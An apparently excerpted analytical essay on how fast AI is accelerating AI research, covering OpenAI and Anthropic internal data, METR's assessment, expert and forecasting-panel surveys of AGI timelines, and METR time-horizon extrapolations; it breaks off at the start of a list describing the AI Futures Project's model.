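OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures. OpenAI published a second post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), in November. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which gives the second post's main figures, agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed at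 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run models. By Amdahl's law, the tasks agents do worst will increasingly limit the overall pace of research.

OpenAI's agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without, agents raise the value of each person's labour by about two thirds, so each eight-hour day of agent work would add about 12% of a person's day.

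That is far from proportional, although it reflects the agents' limited abilities as well as their number. The staff were also only guessing about a hypothetical choice. Still, their answers suggest that computing power is scarce, since they thought losing 30% of it would be as bad as losing 40% of their colleagues.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These studies measure tasks or individual people, and a company can have faster workers without making faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of the whole company. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including figures on training compute, staffing and the use of agents. They also saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

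Their main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

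A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so compute can't explain the change. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 but guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) People still direct the research, and most of the gain comes from AI assisting them.

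Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

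Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but he acknowledges that the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position.

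### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have far more than doubled the research labour available. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the size of that increase. She now works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

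She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root formula. Labour therefore has to increase by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold.

Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. That differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. The difference between faster researchers and more researchers therefore matters even when AI is only an assistant.

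Her tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR gave those reports little weight. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour accounts for half of research effort. If labour's share is two thirds, the initial four- to ninefold increase becomes roughly three- to fivefold, and if its share is one third, the increase becomes eight- to 27-fold.

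In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) applies the result to the feedback loop. He thinks a fairly modest improvement in models has produced a large increase in research labour. In the simple equation, L grows only in proportion to A. If L grows with the square of A instead, progress accelerates when 2k exceeds b, a much easier condition to meet.

He is less persuaded about experiments. A doubled pace rules out the strictest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements in algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so progress might slow if those runs stopped growing. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

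### Reasons for doubt

The index covers tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warns that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. The earlier scores may also have been too low, which would exaggerate the change.

The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

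OpenAI found a smaller acceleration at its own company. Since August 2025, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index. That is only 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the period since late 2024, and Epoch AI's figure covers the whole industry.

Cotra's method gives a similar figure when applied to OpenAI's staff survey. A two-thirds increase in labour makes algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast, and if algorithmic improvement accounts for half of all progress, overall progress is 1.15 times as fast. The agreement may be luck, but it shows how much the answer depends on which staff survey one believes. Asking people what they would give up for their agents probably discourages exaggeration better than asking how many times as productive they feel.

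Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. He finds that between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. He uses little evidence from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, so Anthropic may be an exception.

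Some critics doubt METR's independence because it needs the companies' permission to see their data. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR has also criticised Anthropic, judging in May that the company had not adequately supported its February case about the risks from automated research (METR 2026).

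### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In September it again reported no sustained twofold acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97.

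The published estimates rose over the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi lists estimates of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three estimates are consistent, since they all lie within METR's confidence interval, and METR's is slightly below two.

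The two organisations also use different baselines. METR compares the present pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra explains, uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in the best stretch, and now rise by 19. The present pace is then 1.9 times the old average but only about 1.6 times the old best.

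The difference matters in practice because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development once AI doubles the pace. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached that threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The figures can therefore be reconciled, but outsiders can't tell whether the doubling is sustained. Anthropic has withheld the most informative evidence, and the newest of the models that raised METR's estimate finished training only in September or October.

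## What researchers and forecasting panels predict, and how they have scored

Most published timelines come from asking a group of people a question and combining their answers into one date. Each person weighs the evidence however they like. Unlike Cotra's model, a survey has no inputs that others can check later, so readers can look only at who answered which question and how earlier answers turned out.

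Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports recent results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have excellent records of predicting political events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report.

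| Who answered | When | Milestone | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups (170 people) | 2012 to 2013 | Machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI researchers, first AI Impacts round | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI researchers, second round (738) | 2022 | HLMI | 2059 |
| AI researchers, third round (2,778) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers, fourth round (1,580) | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
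| AI researchers, fourth round | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2032 |
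| Cybernews's 103 researchers | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

The milestones differ a lot. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The weaker Metaculus question requires a single system that can pass a handful of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. The stricter one also requires, among other things, assembling a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for questions that include robotics.

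Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. HLMI should arrive later than LEAP's AGI, because it covers physical work and LEAP's AGI does not. Yet the AI Impacts respondents predicted an earlier date for HLMI than the LEAP experts did for AGI, even though they answered 16 months earlier, when models could do much less.

### How AI Impacts gets a single year

In AI Impacts surveys, about half of the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has certain probabilities of arriving, and the rest give the probabilities that it arrives by certain years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the organization then fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published 50% year is the one in which the average curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

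Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of existing by 2040. The average is 50%, so the survey reports 2040 as its forecast date, although two of the three think HLMI will probably not exist by then.

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, thinks that giving a single year leaves out too much. He pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range understates the disagreement, since a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

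The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the milestone stays the same. Sarma and colleagues put the effect at 10 to 15 years, far less than the 56-year gap between the dates forecast for tasks and for occupations. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of its respondents, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that individuals contradicted themselves. But random assignment should produce groups with similar views, so differences of opinion between them could not plausibly explain the gap.

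People asked about occupations may give later dates because they think of particular jobs. A respondent may accept that machines will eventually do every task better than people, yet be unable to picture one replacing a priest or a judge. The later date would then be a forecast for whichever job the respondent finds hardest to imagine automated.

Both dates have moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2116 as the 2023 survey's forecast for the automation of all occupations, down from 2164 the year before. The 2024 survey moved it to 2098. These revisions make the trend toward earlier dates more believable than either date itself.

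The predicted HLMI date was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The date itself hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from about 2061 to 2059, but the remaining time then halved in about two years. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so part of that year's drop may come from a different mix of respondents.

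Three revisions are too few to prove much, but all of them moved the date earlier, as we would expect if researchers were consistently underestimating the pace. If respondents were already making full use of the evidence, new evidence should push the date later about as often as earlier.

### Who answers

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

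With a response rate that low, the researchers who answered may differ from those who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her invitations describe the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents are paid, and about 95% of those who start the survey finish it. She adds that surveys with mailing lists of this size can expect a response rate of around 10%, and that another survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%.

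Most of this defends the answers about extinction, which critics attacked. There is less evidence about the dates, but it suggests that a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier one. In 2023, invitees with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier.

The list of invitees has a more serious gap. AI companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, so the list probably underrepresents the people building the strongest models, who tend to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies.

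Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The poll covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public in August 2026. By September the public's figure had risen to 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Employees see unreleased models and use AI all day, so they know things outsiders don't. But they also chose to work at a company whose founders expect AI to change the world soon, and many of them own shares in it. We can't tell from the poll how much of their answer comes from what they know and how much from what they already believed when they applied.

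Older polls show how much the results can depend on who is asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a vote at a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, where 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said they never would. In 2009, at a conference of people trying to build AGI, 21 attendees gave 2045 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing Nobel-quality research.

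The same selection affected Müller and Bostrom's own headline figure. Their overall median was 2040, which was also the median of the 72 people they recruited at two AGI conferences in Oxford. Their other three groups (theorists of AI, members of the Greek AI association and some of the most cited authors in the field) had medians of 2048 or 2050, so "around 2040 to 2050" is a fairer summary than the single year. Müller and Bostrom left the seven people who ticked "never" out of the calculation.

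AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered, so they had not seen GPT-5 or the coding agents that followed it. A survey with the same questions today would quite possibly give a date in the 2030s, though nobody has run one.

The Cybernews poll is more recent but much smaller. About 22% of its respondents thought AGI already existed and 24% expected it within two years, so the median answer falls just inside the next band, three to five years away. In total, 66% thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years, yet 52% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views.

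### What LEAP asked

LEAP's 2050 forecast assumes that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely this was, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it did, and the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation treats medians from many people as one person's forecast, but it shows that the usual headline, "experts expect AGI by 2050", places the panel's forecast some years too early.

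The event is also defined by agreement among panellists rather than by the arrival of a machine. Judging by the Cybernews poll, people will probably argue about whether AGI exists for some time after the first credible candidate appears.

In 2025 the institute used answers to a similar question to report a 23% probability that the world would be in its "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. Critics in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario when the time came. The institute changed its wording in November 2025, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the figure as a 23% chance in a summary the next month.

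### Dates from company leaders

That summary contrasts the panel with industry leaders who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away. He usually defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human, including the creativity to come up with a new scientific theory, which is a stricter definition than most surveys use.

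His co-founder Shane Legg has changed his forecast less than most. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was keeping his prediction for AGI, a distribution with a mean of 2028, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by that year. The date looked eccentric when he first named it, but it now falls within Hassabis's range.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In October 2024 he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He said it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

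All three have much better information than the average survey respondent, but they also have money at stake. A company that is about to build human-level AI can raise more capital than one that will need thirty years. Early forecasts also invite regulation, but the incentive to make them is still strong enough that a leader's forecast should count for less than the same forecast from someone with equal access to information and no shares.

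Some people outside company management now give equally early dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thinks an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". According to the article, most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years, not a few months.

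### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of old predictions

The best-known attempt to score AI timelines is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. The Singularity Institute, a research group now called MIRI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year.

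More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of laymen, and that failed predictions looked just like those still open. They concluded that expertise didn't seem to help. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

The comparison between experts and laymen turned out to be a mistake. In 2016 Grace noticed that the public data set did not divide people into experts and non-experts, and traced the finding to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts classified the people itself, it did find differences, with AGI researchers giving earlier dates than other AI researchers. This again suggests that people choose their field partly because of what they expect from it.

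The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that spreadsheet, but it doesn't necessarily discredit the forecasters, because selective publication could also explain it. People rarely publish a prediction that human-level AI is 80 years away, so a collection of published predictions will contain too many dates that are soon enough to excite readers but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

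Surveys avoid this problem because the organiser chooses who gets asked, and their dates do not cluster in the same way. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom reprint his results as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they may be head counts. Either way, answers of 50 years or more make up 44 of the 62. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date went from 45 years away to 18. Platt's law of thirty years fits individual enthusiasts better than it fits polled researchers.

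Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large data sets 36%, and those three became the main ingredients of today's models. The approaches respondents chose were not noticeably related to the dates they predicted, so it is unclear what they based those dates on.

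### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts that give a future date for human-level AI can't be scored yet, but some predictions about benchmarks, revenue and particular feats can. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of these predictions and stated his conclusion in the title, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

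| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
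| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming contests. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, issued a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The forecasts were therefore for scores on a flawed test, and wrong answers in the key made full marks impossible. Even so, the 40% score at the end of 2025, before the correction, was already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

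The question about task length is the most revealing because the panel's answers can be checked against each other. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would require it to double about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. (Todd dates this to April.) The result was just short of the experts' figure, so most of the growth they expected for the year had occurred in under three weeks.

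The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the record would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030. If the record kept doubling at the pace those experts implied for 2026, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Either they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters said 2028, which is much easier to reconcile with their short-term forecast. The public said 2037.

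Todd made a milder version of the same mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster trend did last. He also admits he thought about scores the wrong way. When abilities grow by a constant percentage, going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%.

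Reviews like this one, made before all the deadlines have passed, are biased towards finding forecasts too slow. If AI passes the level forecast for December 2026 in July, we know then that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that a forecast was too fast until December is over. Todd's own guess that frontier AI companies would have $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but a reviewer in October could not yet count it as a miss. Several forecasts in the table were still too slow by a wide margin, and this was clear a year before their deadlines. The proportion of forecasts that were too slow will probably fall after the remaining deadlines.

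### The 2054 mathematics problem

The largest miss may be a forecast about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems for which an American foundation offered $1 million each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody has formally validated the result, and Todd expects validation could take several years. If the result holds up, AI reached this milestone less than two years after the researchers made their forecast and 28 years earlier than they predicted.

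If it fails, the 2054 forecast may still be wrong, since the question allowed for other problems of similar standing. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, but the Economist article he links to reports this only as a claim by OpenAI.

LEAP's experts did better than the surveyed researchers, though their question was easier and they had several more months of evidence. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave 81% and the most pessimistic 30%. Todd, who usually expects faster progress than most forecasters, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that a model might be good at hard problems with known answers but unable to find a new idea.

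### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd finds that, for the most part, only company leaders erred in the other direction, by predicting advances slightly too early. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Amodei's best-known missed forecast fits the rule so far. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later it was doing so for some teams, but programmers at most companies were still writing much of their own. Elon Musk's forecast was further off. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human within two years, and probably in 2025. By the spring of 2026 the best models could beat almost anyone at contest mathematics, but people still had to direct them in ordinary research.

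Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is close to its deadline. Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, and the results suggest that this forecast will also prove too early, though perhaps not by much.

If Todd's rule applied to longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. There is no strong reason to think it does, because a leader predicting the next six months has usually seen the next model, an advantage no one has when forecasting 2029.

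### Whether errors about benchmarks carry over to AGI

The people who underestimated benchmark scores also gave the late AGI dates. How much earlier we should move those dates to correct for this depends on why each person chose a late date.

Suppose a LEAP expert arrived at 2050 by estimating how much progress AGI still requires and dividing by the current rate of progress. If progress is one and a half times as fast as the expert assumed, the 24 years from 2026 shrink to 16 and the date becomes 2042. But an expert who thinks AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet can be wrong about every benchmark and still have no reason to change the date. Judging by the Cybernews poll, about half of researchers think something like this.

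LEAP's definition also makes the date of AGI depend on the hardest occupations, because AGI has to succeed in *every* mainly non-physical one, including social work and diplomacy as well as programming. FrontierMath consists of problems with definite answers that a computer can check, and progress has been quickest on that kind of task. A forecaster who failed to predict the rise in FrontierMath scores could therefore still be right about when AI will be able to do a diplomat's job.

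Forecasters have also done well on economic questions. Most expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had little. This partly supports the late dates, because a machine that could do all non-physical work at an affordable price should eventually affect both. That would take time, however, because companies adopt new tools slowly.

However, the maths forecasts depended on more than speed. Researchers who said 2054, and Todd with his 7%, also thought original insight was a separate barrier that benchmark progress would not overcome. If the Navier–Stokes proof and even a few of the other results hold up, that barrier was much lower than they believed, and people whose AGI dates rely on similar barriers have some reason to doubt those barriers too.

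There is little evidence on whether the panellists with the most accurate short-term forecasts also expect AGI earlier. Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the worst underestimators of the past 18 months. Superforecasters have since revised their forecasts more than the experts have. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale, rose by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the experts. Their AGI date is now three years earlier than the experts' date, but still in the late 2040s.

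Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and treats them as rough estimates. The record since 2024 is a reason to move the survey and panel dates earlier, probably by years and possibly by a decade or more. It doesn't justify replacing them with the company leaders' dates, because the leaders' good record is on predictions made months ahead, and the dates they forecast for AGI are only now starting to arrive.

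## Forecasts from measured trends in AI capability

Most forecasters who extrapolate trends now project what AI systems can do instead of how fast computers run. They choose a measure of ability, fit a trend to the results of successive models, and decide what result would count as reaching the milestone they are forecasting. The most widely used measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

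### How METR makes the measure

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in software and machine learning, then ran AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take a person, though the model may work on them for only a few minutes.

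| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

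The measured pace of progress also depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, it released a new version of its task set with more long tasks. METR (2026) reports that this lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The trend is steeper because older models' estimates fell and newer models' rose. For the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

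In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The first four values in the table predate this correction. If the values double every four months, a 20% cut delays any forecast by less than six weeks, so the correction affects forecasts much less than the choice of doubling time does.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose the milestone is a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon has to double 3.8 times, since 12 × 2^3.8 is about 167. At four months per doubling, this takes 15 months, until May 2027. The other rows of the table use a different starting value or doubling time.

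| Starting value | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 4 months | May 2027 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7 months | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours, February 2026 | 4 months | October 2027 |
| 66 hours, February 2026 | 4 months | July 2026 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | 4 months | March 2028 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this interval as a reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally. With the upper value, the forecast date has already passed.

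The last row uses the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, which is at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. An employer would usually want a success rate of at least 80%, and this requirement alone moves the date from 2027 to 2028.

### Too few long tasks

The 12-hour figure is so imprecise because METR had few tasks that long. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. Cotra adds that METR often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. METR calls any value above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable.

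*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks involved hacking or machine learning, which AI companies train their models to do, so models may improve faster on them than on other work.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by May Mythos Preview had reached at least 16. She concluded that she had been too conservative, but METR's tasks could not reliably show when a model passed 24 hours.

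METR expanded the measure's task set in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

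### Clean tasks and real work

A computer program can score most of METR's original tasks, but real work also has to satisfy people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that AI performance "drops substantially" when someone judges the work as a whole.

In OpenAI's internal figures, the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's benchmark figures had passed 2.2 hours by August 2025, so on this estimate performance on real research work is more than a year behind performance on the benchmark.

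The horizon on OpenAI's tasks still doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the four-month doubling time that forecasters use for the benchmark. If the gap between the two horizons stays the same size, it delays a forecast by about a year but does not change the trend.

Naam reaches a less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's data because he uses the 80% horizon. The same rough fit also shows hardly any growth in the 80% horizon, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but these values lie far outside the range of the two results used for the fit. METR (2026) warns that better results on hard tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI also cautions that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.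 If those tasks were harder, real progress was faster than these figures suggest.

### The AI Futures Project's model

A straight extrapolation assumes that AI will not change the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Project tries to include that effect. Simplified, its model has five steps:

1. Project effective compute, which combines training compute and better algorithms.
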